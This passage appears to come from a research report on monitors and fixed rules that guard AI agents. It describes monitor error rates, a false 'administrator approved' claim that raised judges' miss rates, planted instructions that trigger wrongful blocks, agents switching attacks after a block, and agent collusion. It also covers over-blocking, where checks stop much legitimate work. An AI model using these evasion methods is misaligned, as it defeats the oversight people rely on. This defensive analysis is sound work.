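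With a target of 5%, calibration set all 23 judges to block everything. This was due more to the small sample than to the judges, because Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, which left only 17 or 18 attackers' goals. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. The judges also read the instructions without the surrounding history, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with a full record of an agent's work.

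An attacker can break the certificate by changing what the judge reads. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 50, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. The two Claude models missed slightly fewer, which could be chance. The claim wouldn't affect a spending cap, which doesn't read it.

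### When harmful actions are rare

Even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

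90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

or fewer than one in 100. Catching every harmful action would raise this only to about 1%. Reducing the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 47%.

Whether 111 false alarms for each real one is too many depends on what happens after a flag. If the firm's assistant takes 120 actions a day, the monitor wrongly flags about one a day and catches a harmful one about every three months. The finance manager has time to read one flag a day, but after weeks of false alarms she may not read the real alarm carefully. If a flag only makes the assistant look for another way to do the task, a false alarm does much less harm.

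### A deployed monitor's error rates

Anthropic published error rates for its two-stage coding monitor. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reassesses the action, reasoning before it decides.

| Test | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
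| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to permitted harm, because in those cases the agent was trying to help. It is also the least certain, because with 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, about two in 100 flags from a monitor with these rates would be correct.

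In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one of the permission requests they received with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful engineer would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review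 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

After Anthropic gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public, its miss rate on synthetic attack cases from the testing company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. This fits Ray's theorem, since new information can move the frontier.

However, miss rates depend heavily on the cases tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test of 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were edits to files inside the project, which Anthropic's design allows without consulting the monitor. This account is secondhand, but it shows that a monitor's error rate on the actions it reads can differ greatly from the error rate of the whole system.

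### Influence and authority

Some monitors look for the text that influenced an action, on the theory that outside text should not control what an agent does. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can go wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the payment, but the user still chose the recipient.

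The researchers built 24 cases in which a needed value came either from the user or from a legitimate tool, while the action and the user's permission stayed the same. They measured how much the user's request and the outside text each contributed to the action. With both scoring models, moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught only 25.0% of the unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other.

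AgentWatcher, a monitor that also applies written rules to the influential text, did better under some conditions. The table shows how many of the 24 actions of each kind it flagged.

| Outside text | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Conflicts with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, the monitor flagged everything, including what the user had asked for. An attacker who can't redirect a payment might therefore still stop it by planting a contrary instruction, although Ahad and colleagues did not test such an attack from start to finish.

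In a separate test with 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on cut the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 60% to 28%. The researchers ran the two conditions separately, so part of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a firm whose agent completed about half as many tasks would probably turn the monitor off.

### What the agent does after a block

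The error rates so far are for single decisions. After a monitor blocks an action, the agent may try something else, and recordings of an agent without a monitor don't show what that would be. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems that behave identically until a monitor blocks an action, when one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No test on past recordings can distinguish them, although the second needs more blocking to stay safe.

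Ray also ran a small agent through 949 attacked tasks with and without a monitor. A strict monitor reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and reduced successful attacks from 45 to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

In a repeat on 389 of these tasks, the strict monitor prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was on. The lenient monitor prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes steers an agent into a different attack. Some of these cases may be noise, however, because even without a monitor, 45 attacks succeeded on the same tasks in the first run and 38 in the second.

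Ahad and colleagues traced what happened after blocks by AttriGuard, a guard that tests whether an action still occurs when outside text has less control over the agent. They ran each of 14 tasks several times. When the outside text conflicted with the user, the guard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. The guard also blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent did not recover from any of those blocks. A fault in the tested version also let 18 tool calls skip the usual check just after the guard had intervened.

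When Anthropic's monitor refuses an action, it returns the reason with an instruction to look for a safer method and not try to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and requests human input. This limits how often an agent can try new versions of a forbidden action, but the agent can still carry out the action if the monitor misses one version.

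### Can anyone verify intent?

Whether a system can verify intent depends on whose intent it is. Two of the main attempts to define intent formally concern what the agent is trying to do.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause it, and aimed at it. If the aim is unclear, it is enough that the agent knew of an alternative less likely to cause the result. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it is almost certain that the side effect will follow. By these definitions, the PocketOS agent did not intend to delete live data if it believed the deletion would affect only the test system, so a guard that blocked only intended harm would have allowed the deletion.

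Ashton also defines ulterior intent, in which an agent acts now while committed to doing something later, as when a trader places an order meaning to cancel it. Courts have to infer such plans from what people say and do. Ashton argues that an algorithm is easier to examine because its predictions can be inspected. This is true of a program that calculates explicit forecasts, but much less so of a large language model.

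Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that an observer can test from outside. Roughly, an agent that acts in way a intends an outcome Y if there is some alternative a′ for which

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with Y guaranteed]

where E[U] is the agent's expected utility, or how well it expects to do by its own goals. The full definition also excludes outcomes that play no part in the agent's reasons. In other words, if Y were going to happen anyway, the agent would have no reason to prefer a.

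To apply this to the assistant that reserves a conference hall on a date a competitor wants, the firm could rerun the assistant in a test where the competitor has already lost the date. If the assistant no longer makes the reservation, keeping the competitor out was part of its reason. If it still does, keeping the competitor out was not a sufficient reason by itself.

Ward and colleagues prove that this test reveals an agent's actual intentions if the agent chooses the best action however the situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the added sentence drew its attention to the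 danger. The test also has the same drawbacks and limits as the comparisons that can expose hidden signals.

Evidence from inside the agent may not supply the missing information about purpose, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that it is a mistake to call a user's intent "verified". A system can predict that a payment will stay within budget and later confirm that it did, but it can't confirm that the payment matched the user's wishes, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. Feedback is a poor substitute, since people judge a decision by how it turned out and tolerate results they didn't ask for. They therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules separately from an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action fits the user's intent.

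For the email to the printer, the report might read "rules: pass; estimated fit with the request: 20%". A user could learn more from this than from a single green tick. But the system still has to turn the estimate into a decision, and Bhatia and Neuman identify three difficulties:

- The threshold should depend on risk, but designers have no agreed measure of risk. They suggest relying mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action.
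- Designers have no direct record of intent against which to calibrate the threshold.
- A cautious threshold produces so many questions that users start to approve everything.

Separating the two results is sensible because they rest on different kinds of evidence. Bhatia and Neuman overstate the calibration problem, though it is real. Users can often say whether they wanted an agent to delete a file, and Anthropic's 52 overeager actions include some that employees refused at the time. Such answers are imperfect, but a firm can use them to check whether actions with an estimated fit of 80% are welcome about 80% of the time. It should then describe the figure as agreement with users' answers, not as proof of what they meant.

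### The case for fixed rules alone

Some researchers argue that no model should help authorise actions. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, object to relying on rules in prompts because those rules share an input with untrusted text. They extend this objection to monitors, since a second model that reads the same text can mistake an attacker's imitation for a trusted instruction. They therefore want fixed code to decide which actions may run and where information may go.

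This is a strong argument against replacing rules with a monitor. The theorem shows only that an attack with some chance of success exists, not that such attacks are common, but Ray's false claim of approval shows that some are easy to find. A low average miss rate is not enough for a firm that needs a guarantee, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

The argument doesn't show that rules are sufficient. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design does not prevent a user with permission to send email from sending harmful content.

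Baracaldo argues that fixed code should enforce any policy that can be stated precisely, while a model's estimate may be the best check available for a vague one. Fixed code can enforce more policies as systems give guards better information. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that fixed checks work best at an interface that exposes the relevant meaning of a request, as when an Android phone checks whether an app may use a protected service. A label on the customer list, like the one on the salary spreadsheet, would let the firm replace one of the monitor's estimates with a rule.

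The firm can let the monitor block actions but never approve one that the rules forbid, as AIRGuard does with its risk estimate. An attacker who deceives the monitor then can't use it to get a forbidden action approved, but may still be able to cause it to block a payment the firm needs to make.

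## Combining checks and what it costs

The firm can add several checks to its guard, including a supplier register, labels on files, a running total for all its agents, and a second model that reads each email. Each check needs information that the fixed rules don't use. How well the checks together protect the firm depends on what they can observe and whether they make the same mistakes.

### A ladder of monitors

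Pandey and colleagues ranked monitors by what they observe, from one that receives only the current action to one that compares separate runs. They also listed eight ways an agent's permitted actions can break a policy about what the user authorised. For each monitor, they used a solver, a program that finds examples meeting a set of logical conditions, to search for violations the monitor would miss. Each level in the table includes everything from the levels above it.

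| Level | What the monitor gains | What it can now detect | Kinds still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | The current action | None of the eight kinds | 8 |
| P1 | An estimate of what the user wants | Actions outside the task | 7 |
| P2 | Labels on data, including its permitted purpose | Use of data for a purpose its label rules out | 6 |
| P3 | A record of where data came from | Data that arrived by a forbidden route | 5 |
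| P4 | The user's consent for each action | A disclosure outside that consent | 4 |
| P5 | Who delegated authority, and whether it is still valid | Use of delegated authority that nobody rechecked | 3 |
| P5+ | Running totals | Disclosures that exceed the user's consent only when added up | 2 |
| P6 | Tracking of data from one domain to another | Labelled data in a forbidden output, with some false alarms | 1 |
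| P7 | Comparison of separate runs | A permitted choice that depends on a secret | 0 |

The last kind is the scheduling leak, in which the assistant offers slot 10 or slot 11 depending on a confidential interview. The count falls by one at each level because of how the researchers divided the levels and the violations, and a different list would give different steps. Their proof covers the two ends of the ladder. The steps also depend on each observation being available. When the researchers removed the purpose label, the count rose by one at P2 and at every later level.

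Pandey and colleagues then placed six existing designs on the ladder. Asking a person to approve each tool call is at P0 and catches none of the eight kinds, which seems too low, since the user may remember what they asked for. CaMeL, which works out how data should move through a task and attaches permissions to it, is at P5 and catches five. Fides, a Microsoft design that tracks labels on data, is at P6 and catches seven. They based these placements on the published designs and did not run the code, so the counts are the most each design could detect.

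A count of zero at P7 also covers only these eight kinds, all of which concern one agent and what its user authorised. No level of the ladder checks whether a database is live, whether an insurance premium is unpaid, or whether two agents are working together against the firm.

### Following data from source to output

Fides relies on information-flow tracking, which attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. In the design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, labels record who may read a piece of data and whether it comes from a trusted source. Suppose the marketing manager asks the assistant to write to the printing firm about the brochures:

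1. The assistant opens the brochure text, which all staff and the printer may read. The tracker gives the conversation the same permitted readers.
2. The assistant opens the folder's salary spreadsheet, which only HR may read. The tracker keeps only the readers allowed for both files, which leaves HR.
3. The assistant drafts an email. The tracker can't tell which parts of the conversation the model used, so it gives the draft the label of the whole conversation.
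4. The guard compares the recipient with the permitted readers. The printer is not among them, so the guard blocks the email.

If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, the rule for anything the assistant derives from x and y is

R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Trust works similarly. One untrusted source makes everything that follows untrusted, and the guard can then refuse payments and other consequential actions. This stops an attacker's planted instruction even if nothing detects it.

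The guard blocks the email in step 4 even if the draft mentions only paper sizes. Such false alarms can keep an agent from completing legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, policy checks cut successful attacks on an ordinary agent from 152 to zero. But with no attack under way, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the messaging program Slack.

Fides recovers some of this work by keeping restricted data out of the conversation. It stores the data under a name that the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the model needs a fact from the data, a separate model with no tools can read it and return a limited answer, such as "yes" or "no". With the same checks, Fides completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. The agents ran on the older GPT-4o, and a stronger model did better. However, the test had unusually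 good labels, because the researchers marked every field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted.

Fides tracks data, so it does not stop an agent from leaking information through its choice of action. For example, an offer of slot 11 can depend on the calendar's private notes without containing any of their text. *SPA* (2026) extends labels to decisions, so if a plan contains the step "if the busy slot is an interview, offer slot 11", the offer inherits the restrictions on the interview. Pandey and colleagues warn that tracking decisions this way blocks nearly every disclosure an agent makes after reading private context, including harmless ones.

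Labels also accumulate, which researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using tasks of up to 20 tool calls shared among several agents. An agent that called a sensitive tool received a restrictive label and passed it on with its messages, and nothing removed it. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the share of calls that were labeled was about five percentage points higher if messages went through one central agent than if agents messaged each other directly. Spreading the work over more agents reduced the creep, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated the problem, so a system also needs a safe way to remove labels. In the firm, the label could be removed once HR confirms that the draft contains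 no salaries.

Software can instead estimate which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) tests a method that removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow of data in 3.9% of episodes. With this method, the firm could send some of the emails that were blocked before, but there would be a few leaks.

A design's place on the ladder can be a poor guide to its performance. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) ran a tracker based on Fides on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted content influenced a sensitive action. The tracker missed 92 of the 200 real cases and raised false alarms on 106 of the other 200, so it did no better than chance. The result probably understates what Fides can do. The researchers wrote the scenarios to test for weaknesses that their own tool addresses, and 40 of the misses came from four agent frameworks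 in which the tracker flagged nothing, possibly because of how they connected it.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, the idea is that safety can survive even if some of them fail. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three.

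Now suppose that half of each check's misses are a blind spot that all three share. Five percent of harmful actions then get past every check. Each check also misses another 5% of the total, which is 5/95 of the actions outside the blind spot. If those misses are independent, the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent checks. A fourth check with the same blind spot would make almost no difference, because nearly everything that still gets through is in the blind spot.

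In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how checks combine on 560 agent actions that a guard should block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

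The judges may miss the same actions because they were trained similarly or because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang could not separate the two explanations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern on a classification task, where nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a similar result for people. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that different people had written to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

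Yang's results favour combining rules with a judge over combining two judges, but they don't show that the combination would work against an attacker, since nobody adapted the actions to evade the checks. The patterns missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they did not target. A check's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the patterns' misses but caught nothing that three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of the actions the judges had let through, even though it missed 85.7% of harmful actions when used alone.

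The combined miss rate is worse for permitted harm because every action that causes it has, by definition, passed the fixed rules. The rules therefore miss 100% of this harm. If the firm adds a judge that misses 10% of it, the combined miss rate is 100% × 10%, or 10%, however good the rules are at stopping other actions.

Combining checks can also block more harmless actions. Three checks that each block 1% of harmless actions block 1% together if they all block the same ones, and 3% if they each block different ones. Checks with different blind spots are better at stopping harm, but they therefore tend to block more ordinary work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies seven defences against prompts that try to make a model break its rules. The strictest one refused 39% of harmless prompts by itself, and all seven together refused 83%.

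### Matching checks to harms

The firm gains more from a check that uses new information than from another judge that reads the same email. The table lists what is needed to catch each kind of permitted harm.

| Permitted harm | What the guard needs to observe | Suitable check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong file, recipient or system | Records and labels for each of them | A rule that uses those facts | Anything with a missing or outdated label |
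| An action the user did not want | The request and the earlier conversation | A semantic monitor, or a question to the user | The monitor's misses, and bad actions the user approves |
| Small harms that add up | Totals for all agents, over several periods | A shared ledger | Harm without a unit, wrong charges and slow drift |
| Steps that are harmful only together | Earlier steps and the path of the data | Flow tracking, or a rule against the sequence | Combinations that nobody anticipated |
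| A secret hidden in a permitted choice | A second run in which the secret is different | Run comparison, or a fixed rule for the choice | Signals in features that nobody compares |
| Collusion | Records that none of the agents can edit | A check of each claim against those records | Deals that require no false claim |
| A duty that nobody performs | A list of duties and deadlines | A rule that makes the duty a condition of a later step | Duties missing from the list |

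No single row covers an attack that combines several methods. For example, two agents could agree by email to split a payment between accounts that the ledger treats as unrelated. The supplier register may already hold the ownership data that the ledger lacks. Connecting the checks' records is therefore worthwhile, as well as adding checks.

### What the firm can do afterwards

A guard has to decide before an action takes effect, but some facts are available only later. When the assistant pays for paper, it can't know whether the paper will arrive. Later measures can use that information if the harm is still reversible.

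The simplest measure is to delay the agent's actions. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's own changes recoverable and holds back its effects on the outside world until the whole set passes a check. The firm could hold payments until five o'clock each day, so that the guard receives the five transfers of $4,800 as a group. This would also allow time for slow checks, such as running the assistant again with a different calendar, but it would delay every legitimate payment too.

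The firm may be able to compensate for an action after it has taken effect, for instance by cancelling an order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to reverse changes in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

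Compensation often leaves something behind. According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, exact restoration has three conditions:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Restoring even a perfect backup can erase legitimate work. In one test, an agent edited a file and somebody else then made a legitimate change. Restoring the backup removed both changes. Merging the versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve.

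Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 real agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. They put 21.5% at the most severe level, which includes any intended disclosure to outsiders. These ratings are only drafts. A co-author working with an AI assistant reviewed 148 of them, agreed with about half, and rated most of the others in that sample as harder to reverse.

The firm can also reconcile each month's payments with bank statements and warehouse receipts. It will then find that the paper it paid for never arrived. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to the person who authorised it, confirm that it stayed within the authority they gave, and contest it afterwards. The paper found few documented systems that reliably allow all three.

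Audits of old runs can connect events that no guard could link at the time. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent stores a confidential forecast on Monday and copies it into a report on Thursday, in a session with no record of the source. Their tool, NeuroTaint, tracks data through stored notes and rewording. If an action might depend on untrusted text without repeating any of it, the tool replaces the text with something neutral and tests whether the agent would still take the action. In the 400 scenarios, it found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. It took about a quarter of a second per step but did not slow the agent down, because it runs afterwards.

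To find the scheduling leak, an auditor must also compare runs with different secrets. According to Pandey and colleagues, the only ways to detect it are such offline audits, comparing runs before the message leaves, or accepting false alarms.

By the time of an audit, some harms can't be repaired. The firm can't undo the disclosure of the salaries to the printer. A backup restores the firm's own copy of a file but doesn't remove copies that others have made. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of a market price that competitors have already reacted to. A stolen payment may be recoverable for a few days, until the thief moves the money. If the firm's insurance lapses, paying the premium late doesn't cover a fire that happened during the lapse. Later measures therefore help most with slow financial losses, such as invoices that are $20 too high, because the firm can reclaim past overcharges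 and stop new ones. They help least with hidden signals, because the recipient has already learned the secret and the audit can only help prevent the next leak.

### What the checks cost

Every check blocks or delays some harmless work, and checks that ask a person for approval also take up that person's attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied a guard based on reversibility to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs. The guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, and 119 of the runs completed their task without a request. At that rate, an assistant that performs 30 tasks a day would interrupt the firm's staff about 47 times a day.

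People who receive that many requests may stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of permission requests. That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's test provides more direct evidence, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in it.

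Checks that use more information also reduce privacy. NeuroTaint reads users' prompts, the model's reasoning, tool results and the agent's stored notes. An auditor looking for the scheduling leak needs to know why each slot is busy, which is what the firm wants to protect. If the firm pools these records from all its agents, anyone who breaks into the audit system can read them all.

The problem gets harder when work passes between companies. Suppose the firm's monitor estimates how well a request fits the user's wishes and sends only that score to a supplier's agent. The supplier can't check the score without the conversation behind it, and sending the conversation would expose the firm's private information. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that the supplier should ignore a score it cannot assess. The supplier then has to judge the request with less information than the firm had.

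Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy recovery could make developers less careful. If a system can quietly cancel a wrong order, its developers may let the agent guess more often and ask less. Nobody has measured this effect in agents, and researchers still debate whether seatbelts have a similar effect on drivers. They propose keeping a permanent record of every reversal, much as airlines record near misses, and lowering the reputation of the agent that caused it. This would be inexpensive and give the firm useful data even if the concern proves unfounded.

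### When a correct refusal leaves the user worse off

A check can correctly stop an agent and still leave the user with a loss. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, a user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment. The assistant is allowed to pay a holding deposit and send the documents required for the application. The deposit takes the apartment off the market, but the user loses the money if the application is not completed. After the assistant pays, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor detects that this goes beyond what the user agreed to share and stops the process. The user's data is safe, but the user loses the deposit, does not get the apartment, and receives only an error message.

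By the usual measures, the monitor made no error. A person in the same position could have negotiated with the agency, complained to a manager or decided the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the system to offer the user that choice before it gives up, with a short summary of what it has completed, what it can still undo and what the user could lose.

They would also attach a remedy to each permission when the system issues it. A permission to reserve money, for example, would include the authority to release it. This matters because the agency's agent receives only the permission, not the assistant's overall plan. Such a remedy can't recover a forfeited deposit, though, and the summary doesn't help a user who is asleep when the deadline passes.

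An earlier check might work better, such as a sequencing rule that stops the assistant from paying the deposit until the agency has listed the documents it will require. The agency could still change its demands later, but the user would then have written evidence for a refund claim. Likewise, before the firm makes a payment that it would lose if a later step failed, the guard should run the checks for that step where it can.

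### Simple guards or better-informed ones

These costs are relevant to a disagreement about how much a guard should know. Parkinson and colleagues propose a small program that issues temporary permissions to an agent and counts them against a budget. Engineers could use formal methods to check that the program never exceeds its limits, whatever the agent does, because it would be simple and precisely specified. The researchers acknowledge that such a budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but not how much harm it does, since an agent can disclose information in seconds.

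*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) argues that a guard must also cover the meaning of what an agent reads, remembers and plans. In its example, an attacker hides an instruction in a comment on proposed code. One agent stores a summary of the comment, and another later treats the summary as trusted and releases malicious code. Every operation is well formed, so a guard that checks only files and network connections has no grounds to block any of them. The paper proposes a layer like an operating system that would govern an agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions together.

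Their example is a good argument for giving guards more information, but it doesn't require the guard to interpret text. Parkinson and colleagues' program would enforce a rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or contact the outside world. Once an agent has read a stranger's comment and a private file, it can't publish anything in that session, even after it gives up access to the file. The program needs only three labels. The rule is crude, and it also blocks an engineer with a good reason to move private code into a public project.

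A simple guard still depends on correct labels. If somebody marks a tool as having no outside connection when it has one, the guard will allow the forbidden combination, and a formal proof of the guard's code will not reveal the mistake. Parkinson and colleagues list accurate labelling as an open problem. They suggest that a language model could propose labels, which ordinary software could then check against each tool's permissions and code.

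Even so, mistakes are easier to correct when the part that decides is small. If the salary spreadsheet gets out, the firm can find the label or rule that allowed it and correct that one entry. If a model made the decision after reading the whole history, the firm can change the prompt, but it would then have to repeat its tests to find out what else had changed. This supports Baracaldo's view that fixed code should enforce every policy that somebody can state precisely.
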